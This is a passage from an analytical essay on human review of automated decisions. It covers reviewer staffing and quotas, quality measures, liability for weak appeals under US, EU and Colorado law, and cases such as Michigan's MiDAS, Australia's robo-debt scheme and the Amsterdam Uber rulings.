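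Reviewers need feedback while they still remember the case, and it has to cover correct decisions as well as mistakes. It also has to identify patterns. By the early 2000s, the SSA had learned that sending cases back to its judges one at a time did little to change their behaviour, and cases kept going back for much the same reasons. The agency then sorted mistakes into 156 types and mapped which offices and judges made them. This let it aim training at particular problems, and it found that some mistakes recurred because its own policy was ambiguous.

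An SSA judge who thinks the appeals body was wrong to send a case back can also dispute the decision, and the person who made it has to respond. If they still disagree, two managers from each side settle the matter. The landlord's reviewers should have a similar right, because whoever checks their work will sometimes be mistaken too.

It is uncertain how much all this achieved. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, and officials credited training and quality checks. They may be right, but there was no control group, and the SSA had never evaluated its five kinds of quality review, on which it spent at least $11 million in 2016.

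### How many reviewers

Suppose an organisation receives 1,200 appeals a month and a proper review takes 90 minutes. The reviews then take 1,800 hours a month. Each reviewer has 110 working hours a month after holidays and other absences, and spends 85 per cent of them, or 93.5 hours, on appeals. Dividing 1,800 by 93.5 gives 19.3, so the organisation needs 20 reviewers.

If it hires fewer, they must either spend less time on each appeal or let a backlog build up:

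| Reviewers | Hours for appeals each month | Minutes per appeal if they decide all 1,200 | Appeals decided at 90 minutes each | Backlog after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,870 | 94 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 15 | 1,403 | 70 | 935 | 795 |
| 10 | 935 | 47 | 623 | 1,730 |

With ten reviewers, the time per appeal falls by about half, from 90 minutes to 47. If reading the file takes 20 minutes and writing the reasons takes 25, the time left to phone the investigators and check the letter falls from 45 minutes to two. The reviewer can still produce a tidy decision, so a manager who looks only at the output might not notice that there was almost no time to investigate.

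If the ten reviewers insist on 90 minutes per appeal, the quality holds but people wait longer. Within about seven weeks, a new appeal would wait 45 days before anyone opened it, which is Colorado's entire time limit.

New reviewers are slower than experienced ones. On the SSA's old schedule of 15 cases each in the first month, 20 new reviewers would decide only 300 of the 1,200 appeals. The landlord's staff might progress faster, because most tenancy appeals take less work than disability hearings. But an organisation that hires all its reviewers in the week a law takes effect will start with a backlog.

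The remaining 15 per cent of working time comes to 330 hours a month for the team. Having a second person decide 60 appeals would take 90 hours, and four test cases per reviewer would take another 120. That leaves each reviewer six hours for training, feedback and meetings. Managers under pressure tend to cut these hours first. In 2016 the SSA cut back two of its five quality reviews and moved the staff to work that would speed up decisions.

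### Targets that distort judgment

In 2007 the SSA told its judges to complete 500 to 700 cases a year. According to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), the agency kept no record of how it chose these numbers and had not formally reviewed them since, although the average case file had grown fivefold. Of 54 judges surveyed, 47 thought the target was too high. Their opinion is weak evidence on its own, since people seldom ask for higher targets, but the growth in the files supports it. In August 2024 the agency said it still considered the target reasonable but was not holding judges to it because there were too few hearings to schedule.

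The Board of Veterans' Appeals recently raised the quota for the attorneys who prepare its decisions. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, an article by the news outlet NOTUS, describes a survey of these attorneys. About 97 per cent of those who responded said the quota made errors more likely, and 93 per cent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. Their union commissioned the survey while in dispute with the department, which says its accuracy is rising. One attorney gave a more specific and useful account, saying that staff send a case back as soon as they find one mistake, without looking for others, because that is enough to meet the quota.

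Pressure to decide quickly can also favour one outcome. According to an article published by NOSSCR, an organisation for people who represent disability claimants, judges said that quotas made them more likely to approve benefits. A plausible reason is that claimants who win do not appeal. In an office where confirming a refusal takes less work than overturning it, the same pressure would probably lead reviewers to confirm more refusals.

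Targets for reversals are worse because they apply to the decision itself. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 appeals were against wrong decisions. If managers allowed reviewers to overturn no more than 15 per cent, even a perfect reviewer would have to leave 150 mistakes in place. The SSA tried something milder in the early 1980s, when it gave extra review to judges who often granted benefits. Ho, Marcus and Ray describe the lawsuits and political opposition that ended the programme. A federal court criticised its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates".

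Managers still need to know if a reviewer is deciding only three cases a month or never reversing a decision. They can treat either number as a reason to look at a sample of the reviewer's work, without setting a target for either. DLA Piper similarly says that when staff almost never override a system, the system may be excellent or nobody may really be checking it.

### Measures that help

The planted test cases described earlier are the most direct measure. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers of AI decisions misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing in appeals offices. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, though not which ones, and the software must stop a test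 decision from reaching a real tenant.

The results measure the office's performance more reliably than any one reviewer's. Suppose each of the 20 reviewers gets four test cases a month and 30 per cent of the cases contain a planted mistake. Together the reviewers will be tested on 24 mistakes a month, or about 50 in two months, which is enough for a rough estimate of how many the office catches. A single reviewer would need about three and a half years to be tested on 50. Managers should therefore be slow to punish or reward anyone on the basis of a few test cases.

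Agreement between reviewers is also useful, but the raw percentage flatters them. If two reviewers each overturn 28 per cent of refusals at random, they will still agree in about 60 per cent of cases (0.28 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.72). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree in 85 per cent of cases and would agree in 60 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A low kappa means that the outcome depends heavily on which reviewer gets the case. Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong, since they could share the same mistaken belief.

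The Board of Veterans' Appeals has refused to study consistency between its judges, arguing that this could threaten their independence. GAO replied that the purpose would be to find common misunderstandings and help judges with them. GAO has the better argument, as long as managers use the results for training and not to tell anyone how to decide a case.

Where an outside body hears further appeals, its decisions are a third source of information. Only some people appeal again, and those who won the first appeal have no reason to, so a reviewer could avoid being overturned by granting every appeal. Repeated reversals on the same issue are still a good reason to look more closely. If a tribunal keeps finding that the landlord's reviewers ignored letters from investigators, the landlord should reread its other cases with such letters.

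### Independence, pay and outsourcing

The SSA's judges have strong legal protection from dismissal and are exempt from ordinary performance appraisals. A private company is unlikely to go that far, but it can have reviewers report to someone other than the head of leasing, appoint them for a fixed term, and require a senior person outside leasing to approve any dismissal. The protection from retaliation in Colorado's August draft would be easier to enforce if the company also recorded who asked to move a reviewer and why.

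The landlord should still check independent reviewers for carelessness. The ICO expects organisations to be able to reopen decisions if, for example, they discover a "rogue" reviewer. The landlord can do this by sending that person's cases to a colleague, as long as it selects the cases by date or type and not only because the tenant won.

Payment per case creates the same pressure as a quota. An outside firm that receives $75 for each appeal earns $50 an hour if its reviewers take 90 minutes and $150 an hour if they take 30. Bonuses can have a similar effect. NOTUS reports that the department handling veterans' claims offered staff an extra day off and ten days of remote work if they reduced the backlog far enough. An hourly fee or a salary removes the reward for rushing, though it may reward slowness, which managers can detect by sampling files.

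Outsourcing reviews makes sense for a landlord too small to have an independent reviewer. Several small landlords could share a panel and split the cost of training. But an outside reviewer depends on the landlord for the next contract and may be reluctant to overturn too many refusals. A long contract that the landlord cannot end because of the reviewer's reversal rate would help, as would giving a tenants' group a say in choosing the panel.

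The outside reviewer also needs the complete decision record, a way to contact the landlord's staff, and the power to make the landlord renew the lease. A call centre with a script and a daily quota has none of these. The ICO expects an organisation that outsources reviews to check that the contractor follows its instructions, and planted test cases would be a good way to do this.

### AI help for reviewers

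Software can save reviewers time without telling them what to decide. The SSA's Insight tool checks a draft decision and raises more than 30 kinds of warning. It can spot a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a draft that says someone can do a job despite an impairment that rules it out. The SSA found that cases took less time and contained fewer errors where staff used the tool. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that nobody had evaluated it rigorously, so the results may reflect better offices using it more.

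A language model could do more for the landlord's reviewer, such as finding the letter in a 300-page file, translating it, or flagging that the draft reasons never mention it. These uses are the most valuable when time is short, although Colorado's August draft would have banned them along with automated recommendations. But a reviewer who receives a good summary may stop reading the file, and would then miss any fact the summary left out, just as they would miss one that was never in the database.

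The organisation can measure this with its test cases. It would give a random half of them to reviewers with the tool and the rest to reviewers without it. In some cases, the tool's summary would omit the decisive document. If the tool saves 20 minutes per appeal, 1,200 appeals would need 15 reviewers instead of 20. The organisation could save five salaries, or keep all 20 reviewers and use the extra time for phone calls.

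## Whether testing the system should excuse a weak appeal

An organisation that employs 10 reviewers when it needs 20 saves money every month. The people whose appeals it handles badly bear the harm, unless the law makes the organisation liable for it. Most deployers in this position would say in their defence that they tested the software, audited it and bought it from a reputable developer.

### Three answers

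One answer is that careful testing should protect the deployer from liability. A landlord has to decide in advance how much to spend on precautions, but a court judges that decision years later, when it sees one wronged tenant and not the thousands of correct decisions. If the law listed the tests a deployer had to pass, the landlord could plan and an insurer could price the risk. Crenshaw similarly complains that Colorado had not estimated what its rules would cost businesses.

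The low appeal rate also supports this view, because testing helps people who never appeal. In the earlier example, appeals corrected 120 of 2,000 wrong refusals. Better testing that prevented a tenth of the 2,000 would spare 200 people, and a legal defence would give deployers another reason to pay for that testing.

Deployers will do what the defence requires and little else. If it requires only accuracy tests and a vendor questionnaire, a landlord who has completed both could ignore a tenant's appeal without risking liability.

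Another answer is that the appeal is a separate duty. Testing might show that the software is wrong in two refusals out of 100, but that doesn't help the two people wrongly refused. A bank with excellent accounting controls still has to correct a customer's statement when the customer points out a mistake. On the day of the refusal, the landlord could also only guess which files contained errors. Once the tenant's letter arrives, it knows of a likely error in one file and can check it with a phone call, so ignoring the letter is careless however good the testing was.

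This view leaves some wronged people with nothing. If the reviewer reads the letter, makes the call and reasonably but mistakenly concludes that the letter is forged, the landlord has done its duty even though the tenant loses the apartment.

The last answer is that the deployer should pay for every wrongful outcome, even if it was careful, because it gains from automating. Courts would not have to judge how hard a reviewer had tried. Deployers would also have to pay for harm that no affordable precaution would prevent, so some might automate fewer decisions. A rule based on carelessness doesn't have this effect, because a careful deployer pays nothing for the mistakes that remain.

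But people make mistakes too, and a landlord that has to pay only for its software's mistakes may keep using staff even if they do more harm. Suppose a large landlord's staff would wrongly refuse 3,000 tenants and its software 2,000, at a cost to each tenant of $2,000. The software would do $2 million less harm, but switching to it would leave the landlord with a $4 million bill. Liability without fault also needs a clear definition of a wrongful outcome. An investigation can settle whether a tenant broke the rules, but nobody can be sure whether someone who never got a lease would have paid the rent.

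The most convincing view is that deployers have a separate duty to provide an adequate appeal, however well they test the system, because testing and review catch different mistakes. Existing law mostly supports this view, although it makes many claims over weak appeals hard to win.

### What testing is worth in each kind of claim

| Claim | What the person has to show | Is testing the system a defence? | Main obstacle |
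|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a duty to review | The deployer gave no proper review | No | Often only a regulator can enforce the duty |
| Discrimination | Worse treatment, or worse results for a protected group | Not alone, but it can help justify the system | Most weak appeals do not discriminate |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a loss | Not alone, but it is evidence of care | Many courts exclude purely financial losses |
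| Contract | A broken promise | Usually no | The contract may promise very little |
| Insurer's bad faith | Unreasonable handling of a claim | Not alone, but it may show the insurer was not reckless | Federal law blocks many claims over employer health plans |
| Due process | A public body used an unfair procedure | No, but a low error rate counts in its favour | Damages are often small |
| GDPR, Article 82 | An infringement that caused harm | No | The review right covers only solely automated decisions |

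Testing the software does not satisfy a law that requires human review. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that Colorado's definition of such review excludes a reviewer who defaults to the system's output, so approving that output by default breaches the duty even when the software is excellent. A tenant who cannot sue under that law might cite the breach in an ordinary negligence claim, since courts sometimes accept the violation of a protective statute as proof of carelessness. A Colorado court might reject this argument because lawmakers let only the attorney general enforce the law.

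US discrimination law covers deliberate unequal treatment and, in many settings, neutral practices that harm one group more without good reason. Suppose neighbours make more unfounded complaints about Black tenants, and a database stores the complaints but not their outcomes. Those tenants would then get unfairly low scores. The landlord could use its accuracy tests to argue that the score serves a genuine business need. The tenants could reply that a proper appeal would have met the same need with less discrimination.

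Good overall results may not protect the landlord from liability either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employment case, the US Supreme Court held that balanced final results did not excuse a test that screened out a disproportionate share of Black candidates, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices with unequal effects, which leaves more of these cases to private plaintiffs and the states.

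A contract claim depends on what the organisation promised. If the lease promises a review by a trained person and the landlord's reviewer simply approves whatever the software decided, the quality of the software is irrelevant. Even without such a promise, US law generally reads a duty of good faith into contracts, and English courts can require a party with discretion under a contract to use it rationally. Refusing to open the letter might breach either duty. But many leases don't promise renewal, and a court will rarely add that promise.

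Insurers have a stricter duty. In most US states, customers can sue an insurer that refuses a claim without a reasonable basis and knows this or recklessly ignores it. The insurer has to investigate the particular claim, and a report that its software is 95 per cent accurate is weak evidence of whether this patient needs this treatment. Courts can award more than the unpaid claim and sometimes add punitive damages. However, ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, blocks most such lawsuits by people insured through a private employer. They can usually recover only the benefit itself and perhaps their legal costs.

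For US public bodies, the main test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing. To decide whether a procedure is fair, courts weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards

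Eldridge lost, partly because the agency relied on written medical evidence and offered a full hearing later. Testing matters to the second factor because an agency whose software wrongly stops benefits in only 2 per cent of cases has a better argument against holding a hearing in every case. But the court also has to consider what a safeguard would add. If most of the remaining mistakes come from missing documents, a reviewer who reads documents could correct them cheaply.

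Winning such a case may bring little money. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), schools had suspended pupils without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court allowed a pupil only one dollar for the lack of a hearing if the suspension was justified and the pupil could prove no other harm, such as distress. States are also generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so an order to change the procedure may be worth more than the compensation.

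Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial harm and other harm, such as distress. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A test report does not prove that, because the infringement is the failure to provide a human who could change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation cannot avoid liability simply by blaming an employee who ignored instructions. The person still has to prove actual harm, although it need not be serious.

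### Why product liability mainly reaches manufacturers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof that they were careless. Importers and some other companies in the supply chain can also be liable. A landlord that only uses a scoring system is normally none of these, and its appeals office is a service, not a product.

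A deployer can become a manufacturer by building a system for its own use, selling one under its own name, or substantially modifying one outside the original manufacturer's control. Changing the threshold from 60 to 80 within the developer's settings would probably not make the landlord a manufacturer, but retraining the model on its own records might.

Even then, the tenant would probably get nothing under the directive. It compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are the usual results of a wrongly refused lease, loan or job. A patient whose health worsens because defective software refused a treatment has a better chance of compensation. Ordinary careful testing would not protect the manufacturer in that case. Where national law allows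 the defence, the manufacturer would have to show that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

The European Commission also proposed a fault-based AI liability directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence from deployers, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Enforcement in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act would have rewarded testing. A deployer that followed the act's rules on risk management and impact assessments would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. It would also have had a defence if it had found a violation, for example through testing or internal review, and fixed it, while following a recognised framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

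When lawmakers replaced the act before it took effect, they removed both deployers' duty to test and the legal benefit of testing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) provides that complying with the new law is no defence under other laws, and that using automated technology does not excuse discrimination or a breach of consumer protection law. These provisions are from the version the Senate amended on May 6, before the House made further changes.

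The Colorado Department of Law took the same position in its August draft, where a review gave no protection from liability under other laws. A deployer would therefore remain liable for a discriminatory refusal even if it handled the appeal perfectly, just as good testing would not excuse a bad appeal.

The adopted rules also make test reports less useful, because an accuracy report doesn't contain the evidence an employer needs to rebut the presumption that a score influenced a hiring decision. Staney explains that this evidence must show what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree.

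Only the attorney general can enforce the law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If a court treated each of 1,200 rushed reviews in one month as a violation, the maximum would be $24 million. The state is unlikely to seek close to that much, and penalties do not compensate the tenant. The attorney general can ask a court to order restitution, but the tenant cannot make the attorney general take the case.

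Until January 1, 2030, the attorney general must also give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix seems possible. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. According to Lathrop GPM, a court may reduce a penalty if the deployer fixes the problem within 60 days during an enforcement case.

A cure period works well for a missing notice, which the landlord can still send, but badly for an appeal that came too late, because a new review cannot return an apartment that someone else has rented. A cure period may also encourage deployers to wait for a letter from the state before they hire enough reviewers.

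The exception for knowing violations could discourage deployers from checking their own work. An office that never tests its reviewers can plead ignorance, but one that plants test cases and learns that its reviewers miss 70 per cent of mistakes cannot. Crenshaw asked the state to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" refer to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. This would help an office that tests its reviewers and acts on the results, but it should not protect one that ignores them.

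The state's resources also limit the threat. The Senate's version gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. One investigation of a large bank could occupy that person for months.

The hold on enforcement was also still in place in early December. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the suit that led to the hold was filed by xAI in April over the 2024 act. Lawmakers have since replaced that act, so the court may dismiss xAI's claims as moot unless the company directs them at the new one.

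The hold does not change the law's start date or stop tenants from suing under other laws. A deployer that builds no appeals process because of the hold takes a risk, since the attorney general might pursue earlier violations if the court lifts it.

### When leaving out a better review is careless

Negligence law asks whether the deployer took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

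B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. When a precaution protects many people, P × L is the total harm it can be expected to prevent.

In an earlier example, rushed reviewers corrected 120 mistakes in 1,200 appeals, while reviewers with enough time corrected 240. Suppose those appeals arrive in one month and the organisation needs ten more reviewers, at $6,000 each, to give every appeal enough time. The extra reviewers cost $60,000 and allow 120 more corrections, at $500 per extra correction. If each mistake costs the person affected $2,000, those corrections prevent $240,000 of harm, so failing to provide the better review looks careless.

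The amount the organisation has already spent on testing does not appear in this calculation. A landlord that spent $1 million on audits still has to ask whether the next $60,000 would prevent more than $60,000 of harm. Testing matters only if it has left fewer mistakes for the reviewers to find:

| Effect of testing | Extra mistakes corrected | Harm prevented | Cost of better review | Is leaving it out careless? |
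|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $240,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Halves the mistakes | 60 | $120,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Removes three quarters | 30 | $60,000 | $60,000 | Borderline |
| Removes 90 per cent | 12 | $24,000 | $60,000 | No |

So testing can excuse a weaker appeals process only if it works extremely well and the deployer has evidence that it reduced the kind of mistake that appeals correct. Testing that improved predictions on complete files would not have helped tenants with missing letters. The table uses the same cost for better review however many mistakes remain, but in practice fewer wrongly refused people would mean fewer appeals and a lower cost.

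The calculation also needs to include the new mistakes that reviewers make. If the better review led to 40 more wrong reversals, each costing the landlord $1,500, the benefit would fall by $60,000, leaving $180,000, which is still three times the cost. If it led to 120 or more, the landlord would have a good defence. Huq's doubts about human review would matter to this part of the calculation in court, and planted test cases could supply the figures.

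The formula can understate harm. Valuing the loss of a home at $2,000 leaves out a child's change of school or months of worry, and a low figure makes neglect look reasonable. Courts also do not apply the formula mechanically, and in many places they will not hear the claim at all. Colorado, for example, generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss when the duty comes only from a contract.

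Even where people can sue, most will not sue over $2,000. If 12 of the 120 people sue and win, the organisation pays them $24,000 of the $60,000 it saved on reviewers and keeps the remaining $36,000, less its legal costs. At $2,000 each, 30 people would have to win before the better review paid for itself. Class actions, penalties and fixed minimum damages can raise the organisation's losses enough to make the better review worth funding. Without them, an organisation can save money by keeping an appeals process it knows is careless.

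### Whether a proper appeal would have succeeded in time

Suppose the tenant does sue and proves that the reviewer never opened the letter. The tenant still has to show that this caused the loss. Courts normally ask whether a proper appeal would, more likely than not, have saved the lease.

To save the lease, the reviewer would have had to accept the letter before the lease ended. Colorado's deadline fell the day after the lease ended. Suppose a proper reviewer had an 80 per cent chance of reversing the refusal and a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time. The chance that the appeal would have saved the lease is then 0.80 × 0.60, or 48 per cent.

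That is just under half, so the tenant gets nothing. The landlord's defence is that it could lawfully have been too slow to help.

Some courts treat the lost chance as a loss in itself and award part of the damages. Suppose the tenant spent $1,800 on moving and pays $150 a month more in rent for a year, a total loss of $3,600:

| Situation | Chance that a proper appeal would have saved the lease | Damages under the usual rule | Damages for the lost chance |
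|---|---|---|---|
| No stay | 48% | $0 | $1,728 |
| Stay until the result | 80% | $3,600 | $2,880 |

If the landlord stays the decision during the appeal, timing no longer matters and the tenant wins under the usual rule. A law that requires stays therefore protects people during the appeal and makes their claims easier to prove. A landlord that grants a stay also has more reason to review the case properly.

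Compensation for lost chances matters most when many people have the same problem. If 100 tenants each had a 48 per cent chance, about 48 of them would have kept their homes, and their losses total $172,800. Under the usual rule the landlord pays nothing. If it pays each of the 100 tenants $1,728, the total equals the harm it did. But about 52 of them receive money although a proper appeal would not have helped them, and nobody can tell which ones.

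Few tenants can currently use this rule. Most US states that accept claims for a lost chance limit them mainly to medical negligence. English courts allow them in some contract and professional negligence cases, particularly where the result would have depended on what a third party did. An independent panel that the landlord had promised to use might count as a third party, but it would be harder to treat the landlord's own employee as one. French courts recognise lost chances more widely.

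Lawmakers could instead shift the burden of proof to the deployer once a person shows that the review was defective. The deployer would then have to prove that the appeal would have failed even with a proper review. The landlord is better placed to prove this because it has the file, the reviewer and the history of similar appeals. The Senate's version of Colorado's bill requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, so they should have the evidence. A tenant who did commit all three violations would still recover little, because the landlord could show that opening the letter would not have changed the outcome.

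### Passing the cost to the vendor

Deployers often ask their software vendor to cover any claims. This promise, called an indemnity, is usually worth less than it seems, because vendors commonly limit it to the fees paid over some period. If the landlord pays $30,000 a year and the limit is one year's fees, the landlord still has to pay $210,000 of a $240,000 bill.

The promise may also cover only faults in the software. The landlord's staff left the investigations out of the records and the landlord's reviewer ignored the letter, so the vendor would have good reason to refuse. A landlord that ignored the developer's instructions for human review would have an even weaker claim. The landlord would have a much better claim if the instructions left out the fact that the system could not take in investigation results.

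Under the Senate's version, courts divide responsibility for discrimination between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended or provided for. With some exceptions, a contract clause that makes one company pay for the other's own discrimination is void, though companies can still buy insurance. These limits do not apply to an ordinary contract or negligence claim, where an indemnity may still shift the cost.

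How a law divides responsibility matters most when one company cannot pay. Suppose a court awards a tenant $50,000 for discrimination and finds the landlord 70 per cent responsible and the vendor 30 per cent. If each pays only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the tenant receives $35,000. Under the GDPR, each organisation responsible for the same harm owes the person the full amount and can then recover the others' shares. A European landlord would have to pay all $50,000 and try to get $15,000 back from the bankrupt vendor. This gives deployers a reason to check a vendor's finances as well as the accuracy of its system.

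A landlord that outsources its reviews can write similar terms for the review company. It is safer to make the company pay for skipping a required step, such as opening the tenant's letter or calling the investigator, than for reaching a wrong decision. If the company pays whenever it wrongly confirms a refusal, its reviewers will approve doubtful appeals, and if it pays whenever it wrongly reverses one, they will reject good ones.

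## What courts and regulators have decided about weak human review

Most cases about weak human review involve governments, insurers and app companies, whose systems can leave thousands of people with the same complaint. Few of these cases have produced a final ruling on the human review. Two governments settled the largest cases before trial, and the main American insurance case is unlikely to reach trial before December 2027.

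### Fraud accusations that nobody checked

MiDAS, the system behind the Michigan unemployment agency's false fraud accusations, used fixed rules to compare claimants' answers with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. A missing or unsatisfactory reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

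Michigan later acknowledged that it had failed to have a human double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The 30-day appeal period didn't help anyone who learned of the accusation only when a tax refund failed to arrive.

In *Bauserman*, a class action filed in 2015, claimants argued that the agency had taken their property without due process. The state replied that they had sued too late and had no right to damages under Michigan's constitution. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could seek damages. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Because there was no trial, no court decided how thorough a human check needed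 to be.

The settlement covered about 3,000 people, who would recover more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. But the agency had first estimated that as many as 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). On that estimate, the settlement covered about one in thirteen. The judge praised the lawyers for a full recovery within limits set by the Supreme Court, probably a reference to the six-month deadline for claims against the state. A short deadline is hardest on people who don't know they have been accused. The agency refunded some of the people left out of the settlement after reviewing its own decisions.

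In *Saunders*, a later Michigan case, people alleged that the agency had clawed back pandemic benefits without notice, and a judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025 (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*). That is nearly three times the *Bauserman* sum, and the complaint did not depend on how well the agency's software detected fraud.

### Robo-debt and the rulings the government ignored

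Australia's robo-debt scheme used even simpler arithmetic. In an invented example, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year. The scheme spread that over all 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have failed to report $500 in every fortnight on benefits. MiDAS sometimes made a similar mistake by spreading a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks.

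Staff used to investigate differences between the income people reported and their tax records, but under robo-debt the Australian government treated a person's failure to explain a difference as proof of a debt. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the final settlement, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019 and recovered about A$751 million.

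The tribunal that overturned some of these debts repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for them. Its reviewers did their job well, but each ruling cancelled only one debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal them to a higher body, where a loss would have been harder to ignore.

The government eventually admitted that debts based only on averaging were unlawful, and in 2021 it settled the class action for A$112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this sum covered legal costs and interest for people who had paid, and the government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts.

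A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Its 2023 report called robo-debt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*. The report also described an early legal check that worked, when lawyers at the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would need to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no change was needed and did not mention averaging.

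Of these cases, this is the clearest example of due diligence finding the fault before launch. It gave the government no defence and made its position worse, because the documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they knew people would probably be harmed or were reckless about that too.

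No court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, because the government settled again. Beach approved the new agreement on June 23, 2026. He noted that misfeasance is hard to prove, but thought that if the claimants had proved it against the officials, they would easily have shown that the government was liable too. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the 2021 sum:

- up to A$475 million in compensation
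- up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme
- up to A$13.5 million in legal costs

*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. About A$440 million remains after some smaller payments and a A$35 million commission to the company that funded part of the litigation. That is an average of A$3,500 each if every claimant qualifies.

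Most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Those who repaid money they did not owe can get A$1,750 without further proof. Those who made no such repayments can get A$1,000 if they show some other loss or harm. People who choose an individual assessment can get up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, but they have to supply evidence. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the rest by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

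People who answered the first letter with their actual income get nothing from the settlement if the government then calculated their debt from those figures. This makes legal sense because averaging did not produce their debts. But some of them had to spend days finding old payslips, and the settlement does not pay them for that time.

### Two employees and a fraud alert

In 2021, an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's human review of suspected driver fraud as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. On paper, a specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

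On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court as finding the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

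The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The company, software and internal protocols were the same in all four cases, so the interview seems to have made the difference. An interview can also be a formality if the employee has already decided, but a landlord who wanted to show that its property manager did more than sign could start by having the manager phone the tenant.

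The ruling also shows the importance of evidence from the individual case. Uber described a sensible procedure, which convinced the lower court, but the higher court wanted to know what the two employees had actually done about these drivers. If they had investigated, a timestamped record of what they read and why they agreed might have changed the result.

The court ruled on two related cases the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) discusses all three cases. Drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Both companies said that answering would expose trade secrets. The court let them withhold some details, but found that refusing to disclose anything was neither necessary nor proportionate. The companies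 had to explain which factors counted and roughly how much. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, Ola's explanation had to be full enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

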